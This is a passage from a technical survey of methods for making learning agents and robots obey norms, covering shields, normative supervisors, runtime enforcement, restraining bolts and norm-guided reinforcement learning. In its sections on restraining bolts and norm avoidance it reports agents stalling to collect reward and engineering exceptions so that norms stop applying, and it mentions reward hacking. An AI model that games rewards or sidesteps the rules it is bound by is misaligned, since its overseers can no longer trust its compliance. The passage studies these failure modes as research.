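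This comparison does not limit the total risk. Suppose a care home accepts a probability of at most 0.10 that a trip by its robot wakes someone. Calls come from the east or the west corridor with equal probability. In either corridor, the slow route wakes someone with probability 0.05 and the fast route with probability 0.14.

| Robot takes the fast route in | Risk per trip | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
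| neither corridor | 0.05 | yes |
| one corridor | 0.095 | yes |
| both corridors | 0.14 | no |

The fast route is 2.8 times as risky as the slow one. With a factor of 3, the shield allows the fast route in both corridors, and the robot can exceed the limit. With a factor of 2, the shield blocks the fast route in both, although the care home could accept it in one of them.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and be maximally permissive, so better tuning cannot remove the problem. In the corridor example, the robot can safely take the fast route in the east or in the west, but not in both. A shield that permits both of the safe policies has to allow the fast route in each corridor, and then the robot may take it in both.

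*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restores the guarantee by adding a risk allowance to each state. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses how to divide the allowance among the possible next states. For example, before a call comes in, the robot might assign 0.14 to the east corridor and 0.06 to the west, which averages 0.10. Every memoryless policy under this shield provably stays within the limit, but the engineer needs sound bounds on the risk in each state, and these bounds depend on the model's probabilities.

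### The normative supervisor

Engineers can check a system's next action against the norms without a model of the environment. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that does this with defeasible deontic logic (DDL), a logic for rules with exceptions that also handles broken duties. According to Neufeld, the component needs only a function that lists the facts true in the current state.

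The supervisor works between the agent's perception and its learned policy. At each step, it turns the current facts and the norms into a DDL theory. A theorem prover then derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden, and the supervisor removes the actions that do not comply with the norms. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest value under its policy.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player's character collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for extra points. The researchers made the game "vegan" by forbidding this. The program can move in four directions or stop, but it has no action called "eat", so the norm needs a second rule to connect it to the moves:

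$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{eatGhost}\\
&\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{ghostNearNorth},\ O\,\neg\mathit{eatGhost} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{north}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second rule forbids moving north if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or next to it. The rule is cautious because nobody can predict where the ghost will go.

If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each action is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes

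$$\mathit{score} = \text{number of rules applied} - \text{number of rules defeated}.$$

The agent then chooses among the actions with the highest score. This always yields an action, but every norm counts equally, so two minor rules outweigh one against injuring people, and splitting a rule in two doubles its influence. The version by Hatschka and colleagues, which uses answer set programming, avoids this by giving each norm a level and a weight.

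### The Pac-Man results

The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that moved at random. Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies. The "safe" policy avoided all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to eat scared ghosts. Each row of the table covers 100 games:

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
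|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry | eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0 | 0.88 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts the hungry policy ate in 100 games from 170 to none. The policy's mean score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points per game it had earned from eating ghosts, so the supervisor hardly affected the rest of its play.

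The result of zero violations is not guaranteed, because Pac-Man can still end up between two scared ghosts with no lawful move. With the safe policy, Pac-Man ate three ghosts in 100 games under the same norm. Another kind of violation occurs when Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids it.

The supervisor records each violation along with the state of the game. From these records, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. They did not have to retrain the policy. In the next 100 games Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, although it won fewer games. Identifying such places by hand is feasible in a small maze but much harder in a city. A shield finds them automatically if it has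 a model of how the ghosts move.

### Norms that a shield cannot express

A shield enforces *safety* properties, which a run can break only at some definite moment. For example, a robot breaks "call within two minutes" once two minutes have passed without a call. A shield can't enforce "call eventually", because the robot can always call later, so the shield never has a violation to block. The supervisor can't enforce this duty either, because it checks one step at a time.

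Repair duties are harder for a shield to enforce. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni examine which norms engineers can translate into the LTL formulas that shields use. They prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation itself. The negation of an obligation is a permission, and no run can violate a permission. A run that complied with the obligation would therefore have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

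A formula can still describe the runs that comply. The researchers generate one by running the DDL prover on every combination of facts and forbidding those that leave a duty unmet. Engineers can add the label $\mathit{Viol}$ to a model in much the same way. Exceptions, priorities and constitutive norms cause no difficulty because the prover has already dealt with them. Twenty facts give about a million combinations, but engineers need to check them only once for each set of norms.

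The translation becomes less exact when a norm concerns actions, because the formulas describe only states. In the test game, a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The formula that forbids felling trees represents felling as being in a cell with a tree and then in a cell with wood. It therefore also forbids walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies on the ground.

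The method breaks down when the merchant has to be a pacifist. It must stay out of areas with bandits, but if it enters one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The only way out of its home leads through such an area. The researchers compared three ways of imposing these norms:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Formula for full compliance | The merchant can never leave home |
| Formula for weak compliance, where a repair excuses a breach | It walks through both dangerous areas on its way and hands over its goods |
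| Normative supervisor | It enters danger only where it must, and negotiates there |

The first formula makes the repair duty irrelevant, because a merchant who never enters danger never has to negotiate. The second drops the duty to stay out of danger. This would be unacceptable for a more serious norm, as in the well-known deontic logic puzzle where "if you kill, kill gently" does not permit gentle killing.

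The comparison is weaker than it looks because no suitable shielding tool was ready and the researchers picked the best paths under the formulas by hand. The failure also comes from using a single formula to handle both duties. A planner that ranks the duties, like the planners for the blocked lane, could keep the merchant out of danger when possible and make it negotiate when danger is unavoidable.

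The supervisor handled the merchant well because the only unavoidable danger was next to the merchant's home. It cannot steer an agent away from danger several steps ahead, so it would not stop the robot that cannot reverse from entering the doorway. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this limitation to the complete separation between the policy and the reasoning about norms. That separation also lets engineers change a norm without retraining the agent.

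### SLEEC@run.time

Shields and the supervisor mostly filter actions that the agent could already choose, but a SLEEC rule may require something outside the controller's task, such as alerting a nurse during a training session. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built SLEEC@run.time to impose such duties. Their example is a humanoid robot that must follow nine rules while guiding patients with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

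The software has three main parts. A *monitor* turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the room is too warm" for a reading of 26 °C or more. An *enforcer*, here in a narrower sense of the word, evaluates the rules and returns the obligations that now apply. An *executor* translates these into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which carries them out before anything it had already planned. Engineers can upload new rules while the robot is running without changing its other software. Like the supervisor, the system responds to the current situation and does not plan for future ones.

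To test it, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions and listed the obligations that the rules should produce in each. The system returned the expected obligations every time. The command arrived on average 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average delay. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it averaged only 15 milliseconds for a rule set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a car.

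These results show that the software executes the rules as written, quickly enough for a robot that talks to patients. Whether the robot would behave well was not tested, because a test program supplied the conditions in place of the sensors and recorded the commands in place of the motors. The robot might still fail to notice that a patient was in pain, or the nurse might not get the message. De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but this prototype does not yet carry out delays or deadlines.

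Nor could the test reveal a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the same rules. The rule for training sessions reads its exceptions in nested order, so each row of this table applies only if all the conditions above it hold too:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The user is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| The user did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the user |
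| The robot has already encouraged the user | Ask the user how to continue |
| The exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupted the session. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. But if a patient completes every repetition and then reports a sharp pain in the knee, the second condition is false, so the last row never applies and the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise. A test case with these values counts as a success if the robot does so. To fix this, the panel would have to add a separate rule for pain and also limit the old rule to patients without physical problems, because otherwise the old rule would still require the next exercise.

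## Training a learning agent to comply

An enforcer can stop a car at the edge of private land that it may not enter, but the car then has to turn back and look for another way. Neufeld uses this example to argue that an agent should learn about norms while it learns its task, so that it picks a lawful route from the start. Most of the methods below use *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. When the action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent corrects the estimate:

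$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest way to include a norm is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 3 units of reward and breaks the norm with probability 0.2. The agent avoids the shortcut only if $0.2\lambda > 3$, so the penalty must exceed 15. With a penalty of 14, the agent takes the shortcut every time, just as it would with no penalty.

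This threshold depends on details of the task that have nothing to do with how serious the violation is:

| Change to the example | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Engineers double all the task rewards | 30 |
| The violation comes ten steps after the gain, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 43 |
| The shortcut breaks the rule with probability 0.02 | 150 |

Engineers often don't know these probabilities before training, and one task may contain many shortcuts. If they set an enormous penalty to be safe, the agent may learn to avoid the task altogether when every way of doing it carries some risk. For example, if a delivery is worth 10 units and the safest route breaks a rule once in a thousand trips, a penalty above 10,000 makes it best for the robot never to leave its dock.

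### Computing the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, compute the smallest weight $w$ that is large enough. They keep the task and ethical rewards separate, so every policy has two values, which they combine as $V_{\text{task}} + w\,V_{\text{norm}}$. In Neufeld's simplified version, $V_{\text{norm}}$ is minus the expected discounted number of violations. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher $V_{\text{norm}}$ in any state, and *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the most task reward among ethical policies.

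The next table adds a third policy to the shortcut example:

| Policy | Task reward | Expected violations | Total at $w=2$ | Total at $w=10$ | Total at $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 13 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 11 | 9 |
| Shortcut at full speed | 14 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 8 | 2 |

The long way beats the shortcut when $w$ exceeds $3/0.2 = 15$, and it beats the shortcut at full speed when $w$ exceeds $4/0.6 \approx 6.7$. The weight has to pass the larger of the two figures. In general, if $\pi^*$ is the ethical-optimal policy,

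$$w > \max_{\pi} \frac{V_{\text{task}}(\pi) - V_{\text{task}}(\pi^*)}{V_{\text{norm}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{norm}}(\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the policies with more expected violations than $\pi^*$. The inequality must hold in every state.

A realistic task has too many policies to list. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore use *convex hull value iteration*, an algorithm that computes, for each state, only the pairs of values that are best for some weight. They find the smallest sufficient weight from these pairs. They also prove that if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight at which every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical-optimal.

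The computation needs accurate probabilities and a model small enough to store a set of pairs for every state. If the shortcut really breaks the rule with probability 0.1, the weight has to exceed 30, and an agent trained with a weight of 16 will take the shortcut. An ethical policy in this sense may still break rules, because it only has to break them as rarely as possible. Someone also has to write the ethical reward by hand, which is hard when the norms have exceptions and definitions.

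### Letting a theorem prover decide when to punish

Neufeld's *norm-guided reinforcement learning* automates this last step. It uses the normative supervisor's theorem prover to assess actions during training rather than to filter them. Whenever the agent acts, the prover derives from the norms and the current facts whether the action was forbidden. If it was, the agent receives a penalty in a separate norm reward.

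Engineers can then state norms in abstract terms. In Neufeld's version of Pac-Man, the character must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives the ban on eating blue ghosts from these rules, so engineers don't have to write a penalty for it.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical. Doubling it doubles the norm value of every policy, so the policies keep the same order. The problem with the shortcut remains, however, because the engineer still has to choose the weight $w$, and halving the penalty means doubling the weight. In a second version of the method, which needs no weight, the agent considers only the actions with the highest norm value and chooses among them by task value.

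Neufeld tested both versions in a maze of 15 cells with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided, either version | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided, either version | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

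Norm-guided training reduced violations by five sixths, and adding the supervisor removed nearly all the rest. Most of the violations left after training must therefore have been avoidable, so even in this tiny maze the agent had not learned an ethical policy. The supervisor also prevented violations without this training, but the agent then lost more than half its games because it had never learned to play within the rules.

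The method cannot handle broken duties properly. Suppose a care robot can call for help, sound a siren or go on cooking, but only one at a time. As before, it must call when there is smoke, or else sound the siren. The duty to call therefore also forbids the other two actions. This strict ban defeats the duty to sound the siren, so the robot receives the same penalty for sounding the siren as for cooking and has no reason to prefer the siren.

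Conflicts between norms cause a similar problem. An agent that follows the stronger of two conflicting norms receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one, so it does not learn to avoid such conflicts. Neufeld considers the lack of a penalty right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but not for an agent whose own actions caused the conflict.

### Restraining bolts

The prover has to run at every step of training, and it checks each action in isolation. *Restraining bolts* handle rules about sequences of events and need no prover. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took the name from a *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey. They write each rule in LTL for finite traces, and a program converts it into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress towards satisfying it.

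One of their examples is a robot that serves a party. It must bring each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. For a single guest, the automaton needs five states: nothing served, drink served, snack served, both served, and rule broken. Training then works as follows:

1. After each action, the bolt uses its own sensors to update the automaton.
2. The bolt adds the automaton's state to the state on which the robot bases its choices, which gives the robot a memory of what it has served.
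3. When the automaton reaches "both served", the robot receives an extra reward.
4. The robot learns from the sum of its own reward and the extra reward, using ordinary Q-learning or a similar algorithm.

The robot itself has no information about the guests' ages, but in the experiment it could learn whom not to serve alcohol because each guest sat in a fixed place. If a child and an adult swapped seats after training, the robot would bring the wrong drink. With two guests and four deliveries, it learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation.

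A bolt can work with different agents. In the arcade game *Breakout*, De Giacomo and colleagues gave the same rule to two agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot. The rule was that the player must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Both agents learned to follow it; the first trained for an hour and the second for five minutes.

De Giacomo and colleagues do not specify how large the extra reward should be, and they do not guarantee that the agent will obey the rule, even after training. If the agent cannot satisfy the rule, the bolt only encourages it to come as close as the rewards allow.

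### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Many norms apply only in certain situations, and an agent complies with them whenever those situations do not arise. A restraining bolt that gives a reward for compliance therefore rewards the agent even when it does nothing relevant to the norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that their agents prolonged the run to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

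They show the problem on a small map for the merchant of the previous section. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it unloads at the market, and it must not fell trees. The bolt pays $r$ points for every step at which the merchant has not just broken the rule. Starting from an area with bandits, the merchant has three options:

- **Obey:** fight the bandits, collect only ore and take it to market.
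- **Disobey:** fell the tree as well, and lose the bolt's payment for one step.
- **Stall:** stay with the bandits and keep trying to escape, until the run ends after 15 failed attempts with a loss of 50 points.

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is worth more than disobeying only if the reward $r$ is above 103.1, and worth more than stalling only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no reward meets both conditions.

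Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the scheme with a *normative* restraining bolt, in which the formula describes a violation and the agent is penalised whenever one occurs. The merchant then gains nothing by stalling, so only the lower limit remains, and any penalty above 103.1 makes obeying the best of the three options.

Different kinds of duty need different formulas. In the table, $\beta$ is the situation that triggers the duty, $\alpha$ is what the agent must do or maintain, and $\delta$ is the deadline:

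| Duty | Violation | Example for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Do $\alpha$ at once | $\mathcal{F}(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ | The user asks a question and the robot does not answer |
| Maintain $\alpha$ until $\delta$ | $\mathcal{F}(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta\,\mathcal{U}\,\neg\alpha))$ | After an alarm, the robot locks the door before the emergency crew arrives |
| Achieve $\alpha$ before $\delta$ | $\mathcal{F}(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\,\mathcal{U}\,\delta))$ | Two minutes pass after a smoke alarm without a call |

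Each exception has its own formula, which identifies the violations that a permission excuses. The automaton resets after each violation, so the agent is penalised again if it repeats the violation. The formulas can also include actions, which avoids the problem of the merchant appearing to have felled a tree after walking from it to a cell with wood.

A repair duty is another norm with its own penalty. For the robot that must call or else sound the siren, the two violations are $\mathcal{F}(\mathit{smoke} \wedge \neg\mathit{call})$ and $\mathcal{F}(\mathit{smoke} \wedge \neg\mathit{call} \wedge \neg\mathit{siren})$. A robot that sounds the siren incurs only the first penalty, while one that goes on cooking incurs both. The robot therefore has a reason to sound the siren, which it lacked under norm-guided learning.

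### Putting the norms in order

Engineers still had to find the penalties by trial and error, which is difficult when some norms matter more than others. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a way to compute them. The method gives each norm its own value function, ranks the norms, and uses convex hull value iteration and linear programming to find weights that enforce the ranking.

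An invented example shows why such weights are hard to guess. Suppose a robot's quiet-hours rule needs a weight above 15 to outweigh its task, and an engineer sets it to 16. The duty to call for help ranks higher. In one state, the robot can make a noise that certainly breaks the quiet-hours rule but lowers the chance of failing to call for help by 0.1. Ignoring any effect on the task, the robot will make the noise only if the duty's weight is above 160. A third norm that ranked above the duty to call, with the same trade-off between them, would need a weight above 1,600.

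If the norms never conflict, the aim is a *maximally compliant* policy, which minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm at once. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms. This condition fails in a dilemma, where obeying one norm means violating another. The agent then follows the ranking of the norms lexicographically, as the planners do at the blocked lane.

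### Norm avoidance

An agent that is penalised for every violation can reduce its penalties by obeying the norm, but also by preventing the norm from applying. ALMI, for example, must announce a meal within ten minutes unless the user is occupied. If it received more reward for doing something else, it could start a conversation with the user just before mealtime. The user would then eat late, even though ALMI had broken no rule.

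Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go out for walks. In one version of Pac-Man, for example, the character may eat an orange ghost only in self-defence, when the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to walk up to orange ghosts. An agent that avoids a norm may do its task very well, whereas in reward hacking an agent exploits a badly designed reward and fails at the real task.

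Banning every use of an exception would be wrong, since a car may have to drive on the pavement when something blocks the road. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the agent was responsible for the exception. It counts as responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent learns separate value functions for violations, exceptions and goals, and ranks its actions by them in strict order. There are three versions:

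- **Lex** minimises violations, then acts against norms that the agent itself switched off, and only then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two criteria before reward: reach as many goals as possible, and then depart as little as possible from any norm, whoever switched it off.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses an agent that switched off a norm on its way to another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz compared them with an agent that only maximises reward, in six small cases where every action has a certain outcome:

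| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is a detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Using too little shared energy would give the right to buy more from the grid | Use the normal amount | no | yes | yes | yes |
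| The same, but the agent gives the unused energy to its neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and waiting would bring more passengers | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same at a busy stop, with a quiet stop next | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Alcaraz designed both the cases and the standard of desired behaviour, so Lex-O's perfect score shows that the method does what its designer intended, but not that everyone would agree with the standard. The fourth case is debatable, and Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for anyone who thinks the agent should not buy the extra energy.

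The test of responsibility is also strict. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent counts as responsible for an exception if it makes that exception even slightly more likely, and small errors in its learned estimates can also make it count as responsible. Alcaraz points out that the test misses agents that cooperate by switching off each other's norms.

### Learning norms from reasons

All these methods need someone to write the norms first. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes agents that learn norms from feedback on individual cases. When an agent does something wrong, a judge tells it what it ought to have done and which fact was the reason. For example, a judge might tell a delivery robot that it should have stopped to help someone because that person had fallen. The robot then adds the rule "if someone has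 fallen, help" and ranks it above the reason for making the delivery.

The agent can later cite the reason for its decision, which it could not do if it had only a single number for each violation. But it has rules only for the kinds of case that have already come up, and it adopts the judge's mistakes.

### Convergence, training and approximation

The guarantees for these methods apply to the policy at the end of learning. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, tries each combination infinitely many times, and reduces its learning rate on a suitable schedule. Real training stops long before this guarantee applies, as the 15-cell maze showed.

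During training, penalties do not prevent violations, because an agent learns about a penalty by incurring it. If an action breaks a rule with probability 0.02, the agent has to try it 50 times on average to incur the first penalty, and until then the action appears to carry none. The agent also has to explore. De Giacomo and colleagues have their agent choose actions at random in a fifth of its steps, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator. A team that has to train a robot among people needs a shield or a supervisor from the start.

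Large tasks have too many states for a table of estimates, so engineers replace it with an approximate formula. Neufeld tried the simplest kind, a weighted sum of a few features, in a larger maze with two ghosts. After 300 training games, the results over 1,000 test games were:

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 90.8% | 1.669 |
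| Norm-guided, weighted | no | 91.9% | 0.034 |
| Task only | yes | 91.1% | 0.043 |
| Norm-guided, weighted | yes | 90.4% | 0.021 |

The trained agent did slightly better than the supervisor alone, presumably because it had learned to avoid being trapped between two scared ghosts.

Approximation also caused two failures that the theorems do not cover. One occurred in the version that ranks norm value strictly above task value, where Pac-Man stood still at the start because it could not break a rule there. A likely reason is that approximate norm values are almost never exactly equal, so ranking actions by norm value leaves only one to choose from, and task value has no influence.

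The other failure appeared when Neufeld permitted the character to eat blue ghosts. The agent kept avoiding them because its features included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides which norms the agent can learn, and must recheck the features whenever a norm changes.

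A neural network learns its own features, but it lacks the convergence guarantee that tables of estimates have. Alcaraz leaves deep Q-learning, which uses such a network, to future work and gives no formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of 98 dilemmas like the trolley problem, scores how well agents follow a ranked list of norms separately from their task performance. Existing methods for safe reinforcement learning showed important limitations in its baseline tests.

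## Keeping the system compliant when perception errs or the rules change

Once the system is running, all these methods depend on it receiving true facts and on the rules still being the ones its engineers worked from. Waldner and colleagues tested both conditions by giving a simulated robot arm a set of laws in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) and having it work out the facts from a camera image. In a second experiment, they changed the laws during the task.

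### The cube experiment

The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the one diametrically opposite. The straight route leads through the centre cell, which the law puts off limits. A coloured sign can change what the law requires:

| Sign | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Yellow | The cube must first go to a yellow cell, which works as a checkpoint |
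| Green | The cube may enter the centre |
| Red | The arm must stop moving |

The sign turns yellow early in each run. When the cube reaches a yellow cell, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre, and red if it hasn't. Under a further law, a cube that is in the centre unlawfully has a repair duty to go to the nearest legal cell.

The arm has to estimate where the cube is. A learned model predicts the result of each possible push from the camera image, and small trained components called *probes* read the cube's position from that prediction. This is the system's *grounding*, the step that determines from sensor data whether the facts named in a rule are true. The planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long, discards every push it predicts will be illegal, and replans after each push.

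Each agent made 400 runs, 50 on each of the eight tasks. With no legal layer, the arm reached the goal in 99.8 per cent of runs but kept the whole cube out of the centre in only 11.3 per cent. The agent that discarded predicted violations obeyed the law in 64.7 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 66.2 per cent. These two figures are close because an unlawful crossing turns the sign red, and the arm then has to stop.

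### When the facts are wrong

An agent that had the same laws and planner, but was given the cube's true position, obeyed the law in 93 per cent of runs. Errors in perception and prediction therefore account for about 28 percentage points of the law-bound agent's violations. The other 7 points reflect the limits of the simulated task, so better perception would not remove them.

The errors matter because a cube in the middle of a cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, by at least 6.7 cm for one push in ten, and by at least 19 cm, more than a whole cell, for one in a hundred. The cube can therefore end up in the centre even when the planner has approved the push as lawful.

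Waldner and colleagues reduced the problem by having the planner treat the cube as larger than it is. With a margin of 4 cm, compliance rose to 88.7 per cent and more runs reached the goal. The margin cannot grow much further on this grid, because the cube and a 4 cm margin on one side already take up 13 of the 13.3 cm in a side cell. If the whole cube has to stay on the grid, a wider margin would leave no lawful way past the centre. A 4 cm margin also does not help with rare large errors, such as one of 19 cm. For these, Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to compute a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability.

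False facts also make the agent act on duties it does not have. The repair duty arose 129 times for the law-bound agent, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. The arm then interrupted its task to repair a violation it had not committed. No compliance score reflects these interruptions, because an unnecessary repair breaks no law.

A margin suits a prohibition, where the system should act as if a violation were closer than it seems. The same margin on the trigger of a repair duty would produce more false alarms, so engineers may need two thresholds for one fact. A care robot could stay out of any room that might be the bedroom, but apologise for entering only when it is fairly sure the room was the bedroom. The threshold for an emergency call should be low even though the call is a duty, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fall.

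The system logs every legal decision with the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the verdict. Waldner and colleagues could separate perception errors from reasoning errors by comparing this log with the true positions. A robot in someone's home has no record of the true facts, so its engineers would need a second sensor or a person's report to make the same comparison.

### One rule, several readings

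The law says that the cube must not be in the centre cell, but a program needs to know what "in" means. Waldner and colleagues took the recorded runs and scored this one rule in four ways:

| What must stay out of the centre | When | No legal layer | Penalty for violations | Predicted violations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | At rest, between pushes | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
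| The cube's midpoint | Along the whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The whole cube | At rest, between pushes | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The whole cube | Along the whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

Depending on the reading, the same 400 runs of the law-bound agent are either almost all lawful or only about two thirds lawful. The table does not predict how well an agent built for one of the laxer readings would comply, because that agent would have planned differently. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule with the measurable definition its drafters had in mind. They noticed how many definitions were possible only when they built the grid and tried to enforce the rule, which suggests that drafters need to see a prototype before they choose a definition.

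The logical words in a rule can also be ambiguous, as the drone's alarm rule with its two exceptions showed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes another ambiguity, which arises in formalisations that treat "unless" as an inclusive "or". The rule "open the curtains, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is asleep" could mean $p \vee q \vee r$ or $(p \vee q) \wedge (p \vee r)$, where $p$ means that the robot opens the curtains, $q$ that the user is undressed and $r$ that the user is asleep. If the user is undressed but awake, a robot that leaves the curtains closed obeys the first formula and breaks the second. Better sensors would not help, because the robot already has the facts right.

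### A new law during the run

In the second experiment, Waldner and colleagues turned the sign white at the third time step and, at the same moment, added a law requiring the cube to return to its starting cell when the sign was white. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs. The repair duty took effect, and in 114 of those 152 runs the arm had moved the cube into a legal cell by the next time step. Across all 400 runs, the cube returned to its starting cell in 329.

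Nobody had to retrain the model or rebuild the planner. But 112 of the 152 cubes had been in the centre, where a green sign permitted them, and the change made their position unlawful without any action by the arm. No planner could have prevented this without advance notice. Legislators often handle such cases with transitional provisions, which give people time to adjust to a new law. Here the repair duty served the same purpose, because it specified what the arm should do with a cube in the wrong place. A rule set that is likely to change should contain such duties from the start.

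*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes between relaxing and strengthening a norm in a running system. Behaviour that obeyed the old norm also obeys a relaxed one, so an existing proof of compliance still holds. If the norm is strengthened, the old behaviour may violate it, and the existing proof does not cover the new requirement.

Updating a system can be urgent even when a rule has been relaxed. The panel cut ALMI's ban on calling for help from four minutes to one because the longer wait made the robot miss the deadline for reporting a fire. A robot that kept waiting four minutes would have obeyed the new ban but still missed that deadline.

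### Users who change the rules by talking

Engineers can plan for a new statute, but a user may change the rules in the middle of a conversation. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use the example of Karli, who tells an agent at various times who may see her medical information. Her instructions conflict, and she never says which ones she is withdrawing. The agent treats sharing as forbidden unless she has permitted it, and resolves conflicts as follows:

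| Karli's instructions | Does the order matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First a ban on sharing her medical records, then permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions | Yes | The permission becomes an exception to the ban |
| First an instruction to tell her children about her health conditions, then a ban on sharing her medical records | Yes | The ban cancels the instruction, so her children learn nothing |
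| Permission to share her records, and a ban on telling her husband about her prescriptions | No | The ban becomes an exception to the permission |
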